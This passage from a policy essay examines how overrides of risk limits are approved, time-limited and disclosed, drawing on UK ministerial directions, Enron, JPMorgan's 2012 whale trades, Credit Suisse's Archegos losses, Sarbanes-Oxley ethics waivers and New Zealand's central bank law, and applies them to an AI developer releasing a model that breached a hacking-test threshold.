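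A low number of ministerial directions can mean that the arrangement is working. Durrant writes that ministers normally look for other options when officials warn them about a policy, and Prospect magazine points out that nobody knows how many directions accounting officers have avoided by persuading ministers to change course. But a low number can also mean that officials are keeping quiet. Prospect reports that asking for a direction can damage an official's career, while ministers rarely suffer even if the direction turns out to be a mistake. This gives officials a reason to let doubtful proposals through.

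A high number of overrides can also weaken scrutiny. Parliament had examined individual directions closely in earlier years, but in 2020 there were so many that each got less attention. The institute accepted that the rise was understandable in an emergency and urged Parliament to examine the directions properly. If a chief executive signs 19 overrides in a year, the directors will probably read the last few less carefully than the first.

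An official's objection can matter long after a minister overrules it. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the head of Britain's overseas aid agency, warned the foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, that the Pergau dam in Malaysia no longer looked like a cost-effective way to help local people, and that he would need a direction to pay for it (Slack, 2012). Hurd found that Margaret Thatcher had committed Britain to the project as prime minister in 1988, and he gave the direction. In 1994 the High Court ruled that the aid was unlawful. Lankester's objection had not stopped the payments, but it had left a clear record of who knew about the problem and who decided to pay anyway.

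Some requests for a direction involve no disagreement. In April 2025 the government wanted to take control of British Steel's blast furnaces at Scunthorpe before they shut down. Gareth Davies, the accounting officer at the Department for Business and Trade, wrote that he agreed with the plan but did not have the evidence to say whether it was feasible or good value. Markson (2025) reported in *British Steel* that the business secretary gave the direction so that officials could act quickly. An AI developer would benefit from recording the same distinction between disagreement and missing evidence, with one form for a head of testing who thinks a model is dangerous and another for one who has run out of time to test it.

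Directions can also be very quick. On 16 February 2026 Catherine Little, the accounting officer at the Cabinet Office, asked the prime minister for one, on grounds of propriety and value for money, over a settlement with the outgoing cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant. In *Letter from Cat Little CB Civil Service Chief Operating Officer*, she noted that he could consider the public interest in ending the matter and avoiding distraction from government business. Starmer (2026), in *Letter from the Prime Minister to Cat Little CB*, agreed the same day, repeating those reasons and adding no others. By signing, he took responsibility for the decision, but he did not have to make his own argument for it. A developer that wants such an argument could require the chief executive to answer the objection in his or her own words.

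Requiring the chief executive to sign for an override suits a company where nobody can realistically overrule them. It at least prevents a founder from claiming later that the security team never objected. But British ministers know that auditors and parliamentary committees will read the papers, and a private company gets no such scrutiny unless it arranges it. If the founder controls the board and the papers stay inside the company, having to sign may do little to deter an override.

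### What independence requires

An independent reviewer needs a separate reporting line, so that the person requesting the override cannot give them orders or dismiss them. At Enron, people who were supposed to negotiate against Fastow's partnerships worked for Fastow. A developer could have its head of security report to the board and require the board's consent to remove that person. The board must also be willing to back that officer. An impressive title is not enough, since risk officers at JPMorgan and Credit Suisse let large breaches continue.

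Pay can compromise a reviewer's independence even when the reporting line is separate. McMahon thought resisting Fastow would affect his bonus. The Senate investigators found that financial ties to Enron had compromised the independence of some directors. One of them, Lord Wakeham, received $6,000 a month for consulting on top of his pay as a director. For an AI developer, the obvious problem is a reviewer who holds many of the company's shares just before a launch that could raise their price. Paying the reviewer a fixed salary would help, though few people at a fast-growing company would choose to give up their shares.

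Reviewers also need information that has not passed through the person seeking the override. Enron's directors relied on lists from Causey and forecasts from Fastow. In the case of the 64% score, the testing team should send its results straight to the reviewer, who should be able to order another test. But access helps only if reviewers use it. Robert Belfer, one of Enron's directors, received the LJM2 sales document and threw it away unread. The document named two more Enron officers as principals in the partnership, neither of whom had a waiver.

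The time a reviewer needs depends partly on preparation. Enron's directors gave LJM1 part of an hour, with a reporting deadline two days away. The bank regulators had only a weekend, but their staff spent it gathering evidence on a question they already understood. A developer could brief its directors on the hacking test months before a breach, so they do not have to learn what it measures on the day somebody asks for an override. The hold should also stay in force until the directors finish their review, or an executive could get approval by asking late.

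## Time-limited approvals of excess risk in banks

A reviewer who agrees to an override also has to decide how long it will last. Banks make this decision often, because a position can go over its limit on any trading day and cutting it immediately may cost more than waiting. They usually grant a temporary excess approval, which lets the position stay over its limit until a stated date. JPMorgan gave one in January 2012 and Credit Suisse gave one in October 2020, each for a position that later lost the bank more than $5 billion. In both cases, the risk was no lower when the end date arrived.

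### How an excess approval works

Suppose a bank sets a $100 million limit on what it could lose if a particular client fails. Overnight, share price moves raise the possible loss to $130 million. The risk department reports the excess, and the trading desk that deals with the client has to reduce it. The desk can ask the client for more collateral, close some trades or refuse new ones. If it thinks a quick reduction would be too expensive, it can ask whoever set the limit for a temporary approval, such as permission to go up to $140 million for thirty days while it negotiates for collateral. On the thirty-first day the limit is $100 million again, and a desk that still has $130 million at risk must cut the position or make a new request.

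There are good reasons to allow a temporary excess. A forced sale in a falling market can turn an excess on paper into a real loss, especially if other traders know that the bank has to sell. But the same argument may be just as strong on the thirty-first day. The market may still be falling, the client may still be negotiating, and the desk can also point to thirty days in which nothing went wrong.

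The ceiling on a temporary approval matters as well as its end date. A desk with $130 million at risk and permission to go up to $140 million can add $10 million of risk when it is supposed to be reducing its exposure. A stricter approval would set the ceiling at the current exposure, or lower it every week.

Supervisors leave most of these terms to the bank. Neither the Basel Committee's guidelines nor the 2023 edition of the OCC standards for large American banks sets a maximum period for an approval, so a bank could follow both and still grant a six-month approval and renew it twice. The OCC standards do call for risk staff to tell the board about significant cases in which the chief executive fails to hold business units to the bank's risk rules, and for the bank to consider how promptly managers fix problems when it decides their pay.

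An end date on an excess approval also has less force than one in the law on failing banks, where the bank is closed unless the regulator justifies a new exception. When an excess approval expires, the position remains until the desk reduces it, and the desk usually wanted to keep it.

### JPMorgan in January 2012

In 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The office's main job was to invest deposits that the bank had not lent out. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes what happened. The "whale" was a trader in London whose positions had grown large enough to move the market.

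Under the bank's written policy, a clear case of presumptive escalation, a unit that breached a limit had to reduce its exposure "unless a One-off Approval is granted" by those responsible for the limit. In practice, the bank's leaders took a looser view. According to the subcommittee, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, treated a breach as a prompt for a conversation, which is how a discretionary response begins.

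The limit capped *value at risk*, an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose in a day, excluding the worst days. JPMorgan excluded the worst 5%, so it expected to lose more than the estimate on about one day in twenty. The limit was $125 million for the whole bank and $95 million for the investment office.

On Monday 16 January the office's trades pushed the whole bank past its $125 million limit, and it remained over the limit through the 19th. On Friday 20 January staff told Dimon and other senior executives about the four-day breach and said the investment office was the main cause. On Monday 23 January Dimon and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved raising the bank's limit to $140 million until 31 January.

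Staff had also told the executives that the office expected to adopt a new value-at-risk model by the end of the month, and that the model would cut the office's measured risk by 44%. The bank's model reviewers approved it on 30 January, a day before the temporary limit was due to expire. The office's value at risk for 27 January was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one.

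The approval looks strict, since it raised the limit by 12%, lasted about a week and had the chief executive's agreement. But when it expired on 31 January, nobody had to renew it or reduce the position, because there was no breach under the new model. The office had gone from 39% above its own limit to 31% below it without selling anything. It now had $29 million of unused limit, and its traders kept adding to their positions. The portfolio's face value tripled from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion at the end of March.

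A new model deserves much closer checking than usual when it comes from the unit in breach during the breach. The office's staff believed that the old model overstated risk, and banks do sometimes replace models for that reason. JPMorgan's own investigation later found that staff had run the new model through spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices look less volatile than they were. The bank dropped the new model in May. If it had run both models for a few months and kept applying the limit to the old one's results, the office would have had to reduce its position or keep asking for approval.

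The investment office also breached a limit on how much it could lose from small changes in credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay. It was at about twice this limit in January and more than ten times over it by mid-April. When the matter came up in February, a senior executive had no memory of the limit and called it outdated. From January to the end of April, the office breached its limits and warning levels more than 330 times, about four times per trading day. Nobody can carefully consider an override four times a day, so a bank in this position needs either better limits or a smaller portfolio.

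Nobody told the board's risk committee about the January breach, so the directors had no opportunity to ask why the bank had responded to excess risk by changing how it measured that risk.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested the personal fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, much of it through swaps. In a swap, a bank paid Archegos any gains on a company's shares and Archegos paid the bank any losses, so Archegos could bet on far more shares than it could afford to buy. The bank normally held the shares to cover what it might owe. Its main risk was having to sell them at a loss if their price fell and Archegos couldn't pay. As protection, the bank held a deposit from Archegos, called *margin*.

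In 2019 Archegos asked for lower margins, arguing that another bank charged less. Credit Suisse cut the standard margin rate on Archegos's swaps from between 15% and 25% to 7.5%. The bank also fixed the margin in dollars at the start of each swap. If a swap began with $100 million of shares and their price doubled, the bank still held only $7.5 million in margin against a $200 million position.

Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), from an inquiry by a committee of directors, describes two limits that the bank's credit risk department, which was independent of the trading business, set for Archegos. *Potential exposure* was the most the bank expected to lose if Archegos defaulted, leaving aside the worst 5% of outcomes, and its limit was $20 million. *Scenario exposure* was the loss in a specified market crash, and its limit was $250 million. Archegos was far over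 both for most of 2020.

| Date in 2020 | Measure | Reading | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Potential exposure | Over $200 million | $20 million | Credit risk staff asked the business if it was comfortable with the margins, and it said yes |
| 16 July | Scenario exposure | Over $600 million | $250 million | Staff discussed a new way of setting margins |
| 22 July | Scenario exposure | $828 million | $250 million | The discussions trailed off |
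| August | Potential exposure | Nearly $530 million | $20 million | Archegos appeared on a list of offenders sent to a credit control group |
| 1 September | Scenario exposure under a milder scenario | Nearly $500 million | $250 million | A new committee reviewed Archegos later that month |

Staff responded weakly to the potential exposure figures partly because they had stopped trusting them. The bank had changed how it calculated potential exposure in January 2020, and both the business and the credit risk department doubted the results for all clients. Their doubts may have been reasonable, but scenario exposure, a separate measure, also showed Archegos far above its limit.

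By late August the credit risk department was insisting that Archegos should not add to its largest positions at the existing margins. The business argued for replacing the scenario the bank had used to test Archegos, "Severe Equity Crash", with a milder one called "Bad Week". It reasoned that Archegos held shares in large companies that were easy to sell, and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. The credit risk department agreed and used the milder scenario from September 2020 to February 2021.

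The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), in which the UK's bank supervisor fined two Credit Suisse subsidiaries £87 million, criticises this decision. The shares were easy to sell in ordinary amounts, but Archegos's holdings were so concentrated that a bank would struggle to sell them all. Risk managers told the regulator that clients like this were rarely measured against "Bad Week".

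Even under the milder scenario, Archegos was at nearly twice its limit. At the end of September, it was reviewed by a new committee of senior executives, which the bank had set up after losing $214 million on another failed hedge fund. The head of the business's own risk team told the committee that staff had already agreed on steps to deal with the breaches and that Archegos had never missed a margin payment. The committee asked the credit risk department to report any changes and to bring Archegos back to a future meeting. It set no deadline for ending the breaches or for that follow-up, and it did not discuss Archegos again until 8 March 2021.

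### An approval and its extension

The temporary approval came a few days after the September meeting. The swaps were held in a British subsidiary that had its own limit on how much it could lose on a client in a severe scenario. Credit risk staff in New York proposed raising that limit for Archegos to $900 million until the end of November. This was only $100 million below the subsidiary's limit for important governments and for clearing houses with the highest credit rating. Archegos had an internal rating of BB-, and the Prudential Regulation Authority found no sign that anybody had considered whether a client with that rating should have a limit so close to the one for those governments and clearing houses.

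The proposal's supporters noted that Archegos had been willing to reduce its exposure in the past and that the bank could raise margins on any day. They also warned that a sudden increase in margins could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". This warning weakens their argument about margins, because the right to raise them protects a bank only if it is prepared to use it. According to Credit Suisse, the business appears to have had no intention of doing so, for fear of alienating Archegos.

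Credit risk staff in London analysed the proposal and identified some drawbacks, but recommended approval without passing these on. The senior risk officer who received the recommendation approved it the same day, "without comment". The officer may have assumed that the London staff had dealt with any problems. A form that required the strongest argument against the approval, as well as the reasons for it, would have made the drawbacks harder to leave out.

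A month later the subsidiary had done nothing to reduce the exposure. Staff explained they had focused on moving Archegos's swaps to another British subsidiary, which had a larger balance sheet and tolerated more risk. They had hoped to finish by the end of November but did not, so the credit risk department asked to extend the approval to the end of December. The department noted in its request that the exposure had not changed much. Senior risk managers granted the extension the next morning.

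The swaps moved on 18 December. Archegos was immediately over the new subsidiary's $800 million ceiling too, and it was still well over its own $250 million limit. To complete the move, the business's risk team had agreed to give up contract terms that might have protected the bank. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that the move had delayed measures to reduce the risk while concern about it was growing.

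In January 2021 the credit risk department downgraded Archegos to B+, because its portfolio had become more concentrated and it was borrowing more heavily. The bank's guidance for that rating was a maximum potential exposure of $10 million. In the same review the department proposed raising Archegos's limit from $20 million to $50 million. A senior risk manager called this an "unusual set of facts", asked to discuss it by phone, and approved the increase in early February after a brief call. The department also doubled the scenario limit to $500 million.

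At the end of August 2020, Archegos was at nearly three and a half times its scenario limit. Under both the milder scenario and the doubled limit, roughly the same portfolio would have been just inside the limit.

### The last two months

Credit risk staff tried to tighten the terms in February 2021. They proposed returning to the severe scenario, asking Archegos for another $1 billion in margin, and setting a precise timetable for *dynamic margining*, under which the required margin rises as a portfolio becomes riskier. The business said that demanding $1 billion was "pretty much asking them to move their business". It asked for $750 million instead, and Archegos agreed to $500 million, most of which was spare margin the bank already held.

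Engineers had meanwhile worked out that putting the swaps under Archegos's existing dynamic margin rules would require about $3 billion more in margin. The inquiry found no evidence that the head of the business's risk team had shared this figure with the credit risk department. He asked an analyst to draft softer rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion more. The bank sent Archegos a proposal on 24 February, and Archegos ignored it.

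When the committee discussed Archegos again on 8 March, it finally set a deadline. Staff were to move Archegos to dynamic margining within a couple of weeks, and if they had made no progress by the middle of the week of 15 March, they were to ask for $250 million. That was less than a fifth of what the softer rules would have required on the first day, so Archegos would have had to post much less if it ignored the deadline than if it met it. The bank scheduled three calls with Archegos in the five working days before the default, and Archegos cancelled all of them at the last minute.

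Archegos also withdrew $2.4 billion of spare margin between 11 and 19 March, as rising share prices increased the value of its swaps. The business's risk team and the credit risk department both approved the withdrawals. The contract obliged the bank to pay, but the Prudential Regulation Authority pointed out that the contract also let the bank raise the initial margin with three days' notice, which might have allowed it to keep some or all of the money.

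The shares fell sharply in the week of 22 March. On the evening of 24 March the head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer learned of the problem, and neither could recall hearing of Archegos before. Archegos defaulted on 26 March. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, more than half of the roughly $10 billion that Archegos's banks lost in total.

### What the end dates were for

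Nearly all the usual conditions on an override existed at both banks.

| Condition | JPMorgan, January 2012 | Credit Suisse, October to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Default consequence | The office had a written duty to reduce its exposure, and didn't | Staff had a duty to keep Archegos within its limits, and didn't |
| Written reasons | Staff cited a forthcoming model | Staff cited a cooperative client and left out the drawbacks |
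| Second party | Chief executive and chief risk officer agreed | Senior risk officer agreed the same day |
| Expiry | 31 January, a day after reviewers approved the new model | End of November, extended to the end of December |
| Disclosure | Nobody told the board's risk committee | Top executives first heard of Archegos two days before its default |

Disclosure was the condition most plainly missing. The others were present but weak, and expiry was weak in the same way at both banks. Each approval was set to end roughly when the bank expected a change in the measurement or in the applicable limit, rather than a reduction in the risk, to remove the breach. At JPMorgan, the new model was due at the end of January. Credit Suisse aimed to move the swaps by the end of November, and the end date was pushed back when the move was delayed.

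An approver could have found this out by asking what the exposure would be on the end date, measured the same way as today and against the same limit. At JPMorgan, the correct answer for the investment office was well over $95 million. At Credit Suisse, the correct answer for Archegos was several hundred million dollars above the limit. An approval that set a target for the end-date exposure, measured the original way, would have lapsed with the target unmet, and neither the new model nor the new subsidiary could have hidden that.

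Both banks could probably have afforded to reduce the risk when the approvals ran out. JPMorgan's portfolio had not yet tripled. Archegos told Credit Suisse in February 2021 that it had $6.6 billion in free cash and spare margin. If that was accurate, it could have met a demand for $1 billion. It might instead have taken its business elsewhere, as the bank feared, but that would also have ended the exposure.

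The seniority of the approver seems to have made little difference. JPMorgan's chief executive and a Credit Suisse risk officer well below the top both quickly approved their bank's request. The length of the approval doesn't seem to have determined the outcome either, since JPMorgan's lasted about a week and Credit Suisse's nearly three months.

A developer could make the same mistake with its 64% score. Suppose leaders get a thirty-day override while the testing team finishes an improved scoring method, which gives the same model 52%. The override expires and the score is no longer in breach, but nobody has built the protections. To prevent this, the developer could end the override only when the protections are in place, and keep using the old scoring method for any model that was in breach when the new method was introduced.

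The developer would also need a consequence that takes effect automatically on the thirty-first day. At both banks, the people responsible for reducing the exposure had argued for keeping it. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it could set its release system to withdraw the model when the override expires, so leaders who want to keep it available would have to make a new request before then. A renewal could also require evidence of progress since the last approval. Credit Suisse's request for an extension would have failed that test, because the exposure had hardly changed.

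### How typical these cases are

Both approvals are public because the positions ended in disaster and investigators collected the emails. Banks have little reason to publish approvals that ended on time with a smaller exposure, and there may be a great many of them. The two cases show how an end date can fail, but we can't infer from them how often that happens.

In 2017 Credit Suisse agreed to waive an extra margin charge for Archegos as long as bets in one direction, on either rising or falling prices, made up no more than 75% of its combined portfolio. Archegos exceeded that limit several times over the next few years. Each time the bank gave it a grace period, sometimes as long as five months, and Archegos generally came back under. Anyone reviewing the record in 2019 could have concluded that temporary approvals worked well with this client. In 2020 the staff who wanted the $900 million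 ceiling cited this kind of cooperation in support. Each approval that ended well had made the next one easier to justify, even though the later exposures were far larger and the reasons for the earlier waiver no longer applied.

*Concentration Limit Frameworks and Linkages to Risk Appetite* (2024) provides some evidence on ordinary practice. For this survey, IACPM, an international association of credit portfolio managers, asked 61 financial firms, including 49 banks, about their limits on lending to any one borrower, industry or country. The firms' answers were not audited, and they do not include how often firms grant or renew temporary approvals.

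Most firms described their limits as "hard", including about 80% for limits on corporate borrowers. The survey defined a hard limit as one that requires a plan for reducing or offsetting the excess after a breach, and a soft limit as one that requires only a discussion with senior management. Credit Suisse had such plans for Archegos throughout the autumn of 2020, but a hard limit in this sense does not require the exposure to fall by any particular date.

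The people who brought in the business often write these plans. Among firms with more than $500 billion in assets, 67% gave the business unit's head of origination (the person responsible for making new loans) a role in developing and carrying out the plan, while only 22% gave one to the chief risk officer. At smaller firms the figures were 84% and 24%. This makes some sense, because the business unit knows the client and will have to negotiate with it. A plan often needs several approvals before it can go ahead, and at many firms the chief risk officer or a committee gives one of them. Even so, the first draft usually comes from someone with a reason to prefer a slow remedy.

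The survey also asked what firms do when a limit has been breached or is close to it. Based on the regional percentages, 50 of the 52 firms that answered hold a discussion with the business line, about 33 talk to the client about a possible reduction, and only three charge the business line for the excess. At nearly all of these firms, a business line that stays over its limit has to attend some meetings and produce a plan, which it may be able to write itself. A charge that began after a grace period and rose the longer the excess lasted would fall on the people who decide whether to reduce it. The grace period matters because some breaches are passive, and it would be unfair to charge a desk because a currency fell.

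## Disclosure of overrides

At JPMorgan and Credit Suisse, the people best placed to object to the excess approvals heard about them too late or not at all. Disclosure can deter a bad override, because leaders may hesitate if they expect an audience to punish them. It can also give others useful information. If five AI developers disclose that they overrode the same hacking limit because the test's answers had leaked, whoever maintains the test learns that it needs new tasks. But like a demand for written reasons, disclosure can backfire by encouraging leaders to call an override something else.

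### Who finds out, and when

If the chief executive releases the model that scored 64%, the board is the easiest audience to tell. Directors can see the whole file, including details that would help an attacker, and they can reverse the decision or replace the chief executive. But they may want the launch as much as the chief executive does.

A regulator has no stake in the launch and can compare one developer's overrides with another's. It can also keep a report confidential, but then nobody outside will know if it reads the report and does nothing. Public disclosure reaches customers, researchers, journalists and rivals. They can damage a company's reputation, though they will usually know less about the test than the directors or the regulator.

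The timing of disclosure determines what each audience can do. Directors who hear of an override the same day can still stop the release, but a year later they can only assign blame, which may still deter the next override. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, even notice the day after release is too late to prevent anything.

### Waivers of ethics codes

Enron's board had let its chief financial officer run partnerships that traded with the company, and Congress responded with section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Like a comply-or-explain rule, the section requires a public company to say whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers and, if not, why not. The U.S. Code's *Code of ethics for senior financial officers* also requires the company to make "immediate disclosure" of any change to its ethics code or waiver of it.

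The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted the detailed rules in January 2003 and extended them to chief executives. A company now has four business days to disclose a waiver, either in a Form 8-K filing or on its website. According to Mondaq's *Disclosure of Codes of Ethics for Senior Officers*, the notice must describe the waiver and name the person who received it. The company does not have to give its reasons.

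The rules also cover implicit waivers, in which an executive officer learns of a material departure from the code and the company does nothing about it. An AI developer could likewise count it as an override when a chief executive discovers that a team ignored a hold but lets the release stand.

The main American stock exchanges have their own rules, which also cover directors and other executive officers. On paper, these rules require the board or a board committee to approve a waiver, and the company to disclose it promptly. Nasdaq amended its version in September 2023, as Securities Law Blog's *NASDAQ Amends Rules For Waivers To Code Of Conduct* (2023) reports.

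Few companies have reported waiving their code of ethics. In September 2010 the fitness equipment maker Nautilus disclosed a waiver for its chairman and chief executive, who controlled and had an interest in the buyers of notes the company was selling. Four months later, CCH (2011) still gave this as the most recent example of a waiver, although four companies had reported changes to their codes on a single day that January.

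### How companies avoided disclosing waivers

In *Placebo Ethics* (2010), Rodrigues and Stegemoller tested whether waivers were rare because companies were enforcing their codes. Among 200 randomly selected companies, they found one waiver disclosed under section 406 in five years.

They then checked the companies against a separate rule, which requires companies to report each year on their dealings with their executives and directors. Truth on the Market's *Disclosure of Ethics Waivers under SOX* (2010) identifies the rule as Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K. For example, if an annual report showed that a company had rented a building from its chief executive, and its code prohibited such conflicts of interest, the company should have disclosed a waiver when it agreed to the deal.

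The check found 33 instances in which companies appeared to have broken section 406. In another 70, the company had complied because its code was too weak to forbid the kind of conflict that occurred at Enron. These figures exclude any deals that companies also omitted from their annual reports.

Rodrigues and Stegemoller also collected every waiver filed with the SEC in the six years after the Act, and found only 36. There were certainly others, since companies could disclose waivers on their websites instead, and Compliance Week's *Ethics Waivers Rare, Most Posted on Corporate Web Sites* reports that most did. Share prices generally did not react to the filings. A small effect would have been hard to detect with so few filings, but the most likely explanation is the one given in the study, that companies used the procedure for harmless matters and disclosed the awkward ones elsewhere or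 not at all.

The weak codes relied on a distinction between a waiver and an approval. Suppose a company's code says that no executive may own part of a supplier. If the board lets the finance chief buy a stake, it has waived the code and must tell the public within days. But if the code adds *unless the board approves*, the same vote complies with it, so there is arguably nothing to disclose.

*Placebo Statutes?*, law professor Donald Langevoort's 2010 reply to the study, explains how this reading spread. In December 2002 a committee of the American Bar Association told the SEC that an approval was not a waiver and asked it to say so in the rule. The SEC neither confirmed nor rejected this view. Lawyers learned of the committee's view through their professional networks and advised clients accordingly, and at least one company wrote the distinction into its code. Langevoort knew of no prominent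 case in which the SEC had challenged the distinction. Enron's code provided for approvals, so the decisions that inspired section 406 might not have counted as waivers either.

Langevoort is less troubled by this than Rodrigues and Stegemoller are. Company law has long allowed deals between a company and its executives if disinterested directors know about them and find them fair, so some of the 70 instances may have been good deals. He also doubts that a stricter rule would have exposed the worst ones, because people who are cheating their company don't describe the deal accurately. He thinks a duty to disclose is useful mainly because it makes hiding the deal an offence in itself, which can be easier to prove than the deal's unfairness.

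That benefit depends on somebody enforcing the duty. In the worked example, leaders who face an override cost of 1.5 override only in the benign case. Suppose publicity raises the cost to 3, but leaders can avoid it by relabelling the decision, which costs 0.5 in lawyers' time. They will relabel every time, and the expected loss is 4.2, the same as with an override cost of 0.5. More publicity would not change this, because relabelling avoids it. A one-in-five chance of a penalty of 5 for relabelling would raise its expected cost to 1.5, and leaders would again pause in the harmful case.

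As a simpler remedy, Rodrigues and Stegemoller propose replacing the disclosure of waivers with immediate disclosure of any deal between a company and its chief executive, finance chief or chief accounting officer, whatever the company's code says. It is much harder for a company to dispute that it rented a building from its chief executive than to dispute that it waived a rule. The annual rule already works this way, and the SEC enforces it. In 2023 it brought cases against Lyft and Maximus, according to the law firm V&E's *Related Party Transactions Disclosures in SEC Crosshairs Once Again* (2023).

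For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to report every breach and what the company did next, whether or not anyone considered it an override. The report on the 64% score would include the date the model exceeded the limit, the date the company released it, and the fact that the protections were unfinished. The company would still have to report the release if it called it an "approved exception within policy".

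### The override in New Zealand

New Zealand's main condition for overriding its central bank was that the override be made public. Inflation had run at around 10 to 15 per cent a year since the early 1970s, and governments that tried to reduce it had repeatedly given up when jobs and output suffered. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* therefore gave the Reserve Bank one main objective, stable prices, and required the finance minister and the bank's governor to agree on specific targets.

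Section 12 let the government replace the objective of stable prices with another, but only by a formal order lasting up to 12 months. The minister had to publish the order in the official *Gazette* and lay it before Parliament as soon as practicable. The government could extend the order any number of times, by up to 12 months each time. The existing targets lapsed while the order was in force, and the minister and governor had 30 days to agree on new ones. When the order expired, stable prices became the objective again.

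The government didn't have to give reasons for the order, and neither the governor nor Parliament could veto it. The minister could also direct the bank, by written notice alone, to buy or sell foreign currency to influence the exchange rate. But the minister couldn't use these directions to avoid a public order, because if the governor thought one conflicted with stable prices, the bank could refuse to carry it out until the government made such an order under section 12.

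No government appears to have used the override. James Graham and Christie Smith described it as "to date unused" in the bulletin of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2012), and McDermott and Williams confirmed in *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand* (2018) that this was still true. The Reserve Bank's *History of the Remit and policy targets agreement*, which runs to December 2023, mentions no use since.

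The targets changed much more often. Ministers and governors signed 13 agreements between 1990 and 2018, about one every two years. In 2019 a committee took over from the governor, and a "remit" from the minister replaced the agreement. The government issued four remits by the end of 2023. These were the main changes:

| Year | Change to the bank's instructions |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The deadline for reaching price stability moves from December 1992 to December 1993 |
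| 1996 | The inflation target widens from 0–2% to 0–3% |
| 2002 | The target becomes 1–3%, on average over the medium term |
| 2012 | The bank is to focus on the 2% midpoint |
| 2018 | Employment becomes a second objective |
| 2021 | The committee must assess how its decisions affect the government's policy on house prices |
| 2023 | Employment ceases to be an objective |

### Two readings of an unused power

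The deterrent may have worked. A public order to stop pursuing stable prices would have alarmed investors and voters, so no minister wanted to sign one. Inflation was within the target by 1991 and has mostly stayed low since, which is consistent with this explanation.

The other is that ministers had an easier way to get what they wanted. In June 1995 inflation rose to 2.2%, above the 2% ceiling, and it stayed at or slightly above the top of the target range for the next few years. In 1996 a new coalition government had the ceiling raised to 3%. The government also proposed the 2002 change, after politicians and industry complained that interest rates were too high. Neither change had an expiry date, whereas an override would have had one.

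The count of 13 agreements makes this second reading look stronger than it is. The law required an agreement whenever a governor was appointed or reappointed, and some changed nothing. MSC NewsWire's *Renewed Policy Targets Agreement signed* reports that a new finance minister signed the same text as his predecessor in November 2017. The bank also had good reasons to accept a wider range. It had been publishing estimates of how far outside shocks were pushing inflation off target, and had found that keeping inflation within two percentage points made the rest of the economy too unstable. In this case disclosure showed people that a limit was wrong, although the bank also found it increasingly difficult to decide which shocks to count.

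The easier route was also public. The minister had to publish each agreement in the *Gazette* and lay it before Parliament, just like an override. For the 2021 change, the government used the same kind of legal order as for an override, as the New Zealand Government's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Replacement of Remit for Monetary Policy Committee)* (2021) shows. People also noticed the changes. McDermott and Williams cite research finding that long-run inflation expectations rose immediately after the 2002 change. The parties still argue about the objective in public, and in August 2026 Labour promised to restore employment to it, according to interest.co.nz's *Labour promises return to dual RBNZ monetary policy mandate*.

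Another explanation is that, according to McDermott and Williams, the override was mainly for emergencies such as war, and New Zealand has not had that kind of emergency.

An older New Zealand law shows that a power may still influence decisions when it goes unused. From 1939 the finance minister could give the Reserve Bank of New Zealand written orders that it had to obey. No minister formally did so, but the bank did what ministers wanted anyway. The Reserve Bank article concludes that the possibility of an order, along with the government's power to make regulations, was enough to keep monetary policy under political control.

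The two main readings are compatible, since publicity may have made renegotiation more attractive than an override. On balance, the record shows that governments could change the bank's instructions without section 12, and it provides only weak evidence that section 12 deterred anyone. The list of target changes is far more informative than the count of zero overrides, so an AI developer that publishes its overrides should publish changes to its limits in the same place.

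### The case for confidentiality

A detailed notice of an override could cause the harm the limit was supposed to prevent. If a developer announces that its model scored 64% on a hacking test and that its protections against theft are two months from completion, thieves learn that the model is worth stealing and that it will be harder to steal in two months.

Another objection is that disclosure could harm the company commercially. A notice could reveal an unreleased product to rivals or give lawyers material for a lawsuit. Similarly, a bank that has to cut a large position could lose money as soon as other traders found out.

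The last objection is that disclosure may make testers less candid. A tester who expects journalists to read a memo may leave out a doubt or mention it only by phone. The board then gets a less complete file, and several lawyers will have edited the document to reduce legal risk before the public sees it.

Redaction partly answers the first two objections. The developer could disclose that the limit was breached, what was decided and who decided it, while leaving out the exact weakness and the product's name. But a company that redacts its own disclosures may remove whatever is embarrassing, so a regulator or outside auditor should hold the full version and be able to compare it with the published one.

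Delaying publication suits information that will stop being dangerous. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* is a useful model. The minister may delay publishing a direction on foreign currency if publication would be likely to hamper the bank in carrying it out, but must reconsider the delay at least once every 12 months and publish once the reason for it no longer applies. The weakness is that the minister alone judges whether the reason still applies. For the 64% score, the developer could commit to publishing it after a specific event, such as completing the protections, and set a final date in case that never happens.

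Delaying publication does less to protect candour, because a tester may fear later readers as much as current ones. New Zealand tried leaving out names. When the government set up the Reserve Bank's monetary policy committee, the minister intended it to publish its votes and records without attributing views to individuals, McDermott and Williams report. In *Thinking about the MPC*, a former Reserve Bank official complains on the blog Croaking Cassandra that after six and a half years the public had learned nothing about one outside member's views. In July 2026 the bank's chief economist, Paul Conway, said that members should be held to account for their views, but that he didn't want the committee to become a "soap opera", interest.co.nz reports in *RBNZ’s Paul Conway talks inflation mandate, increased transparency*.

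A developer can avoid most of this difficulty by treating advisers and deciders differently. Testers who give frank advice could stay anonymous outside the company, but the chief executive who signs the override should be named publicly so that public blame can act as a deterrent.

If even a redacted notice is too risky, the developer can publish counts. "Three overrides this year" gives away almost nothing to a thief or a rival, but it is hard to interpret without the number of breaches, because three overrides of forty breaches might be reasonable, while three of three would suggest that the limits don't restrain the developer. The developer should therefore also publish how many breaches occurred, how many overrides are still in force and how many limits it changed. Even a count alone can expose a problem, as when Rodrigues and Stegemoller found 36 filed waivers in six years across the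 thousands of companies subject to the rule.

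## Avoiding an override by changing the measure or the rule

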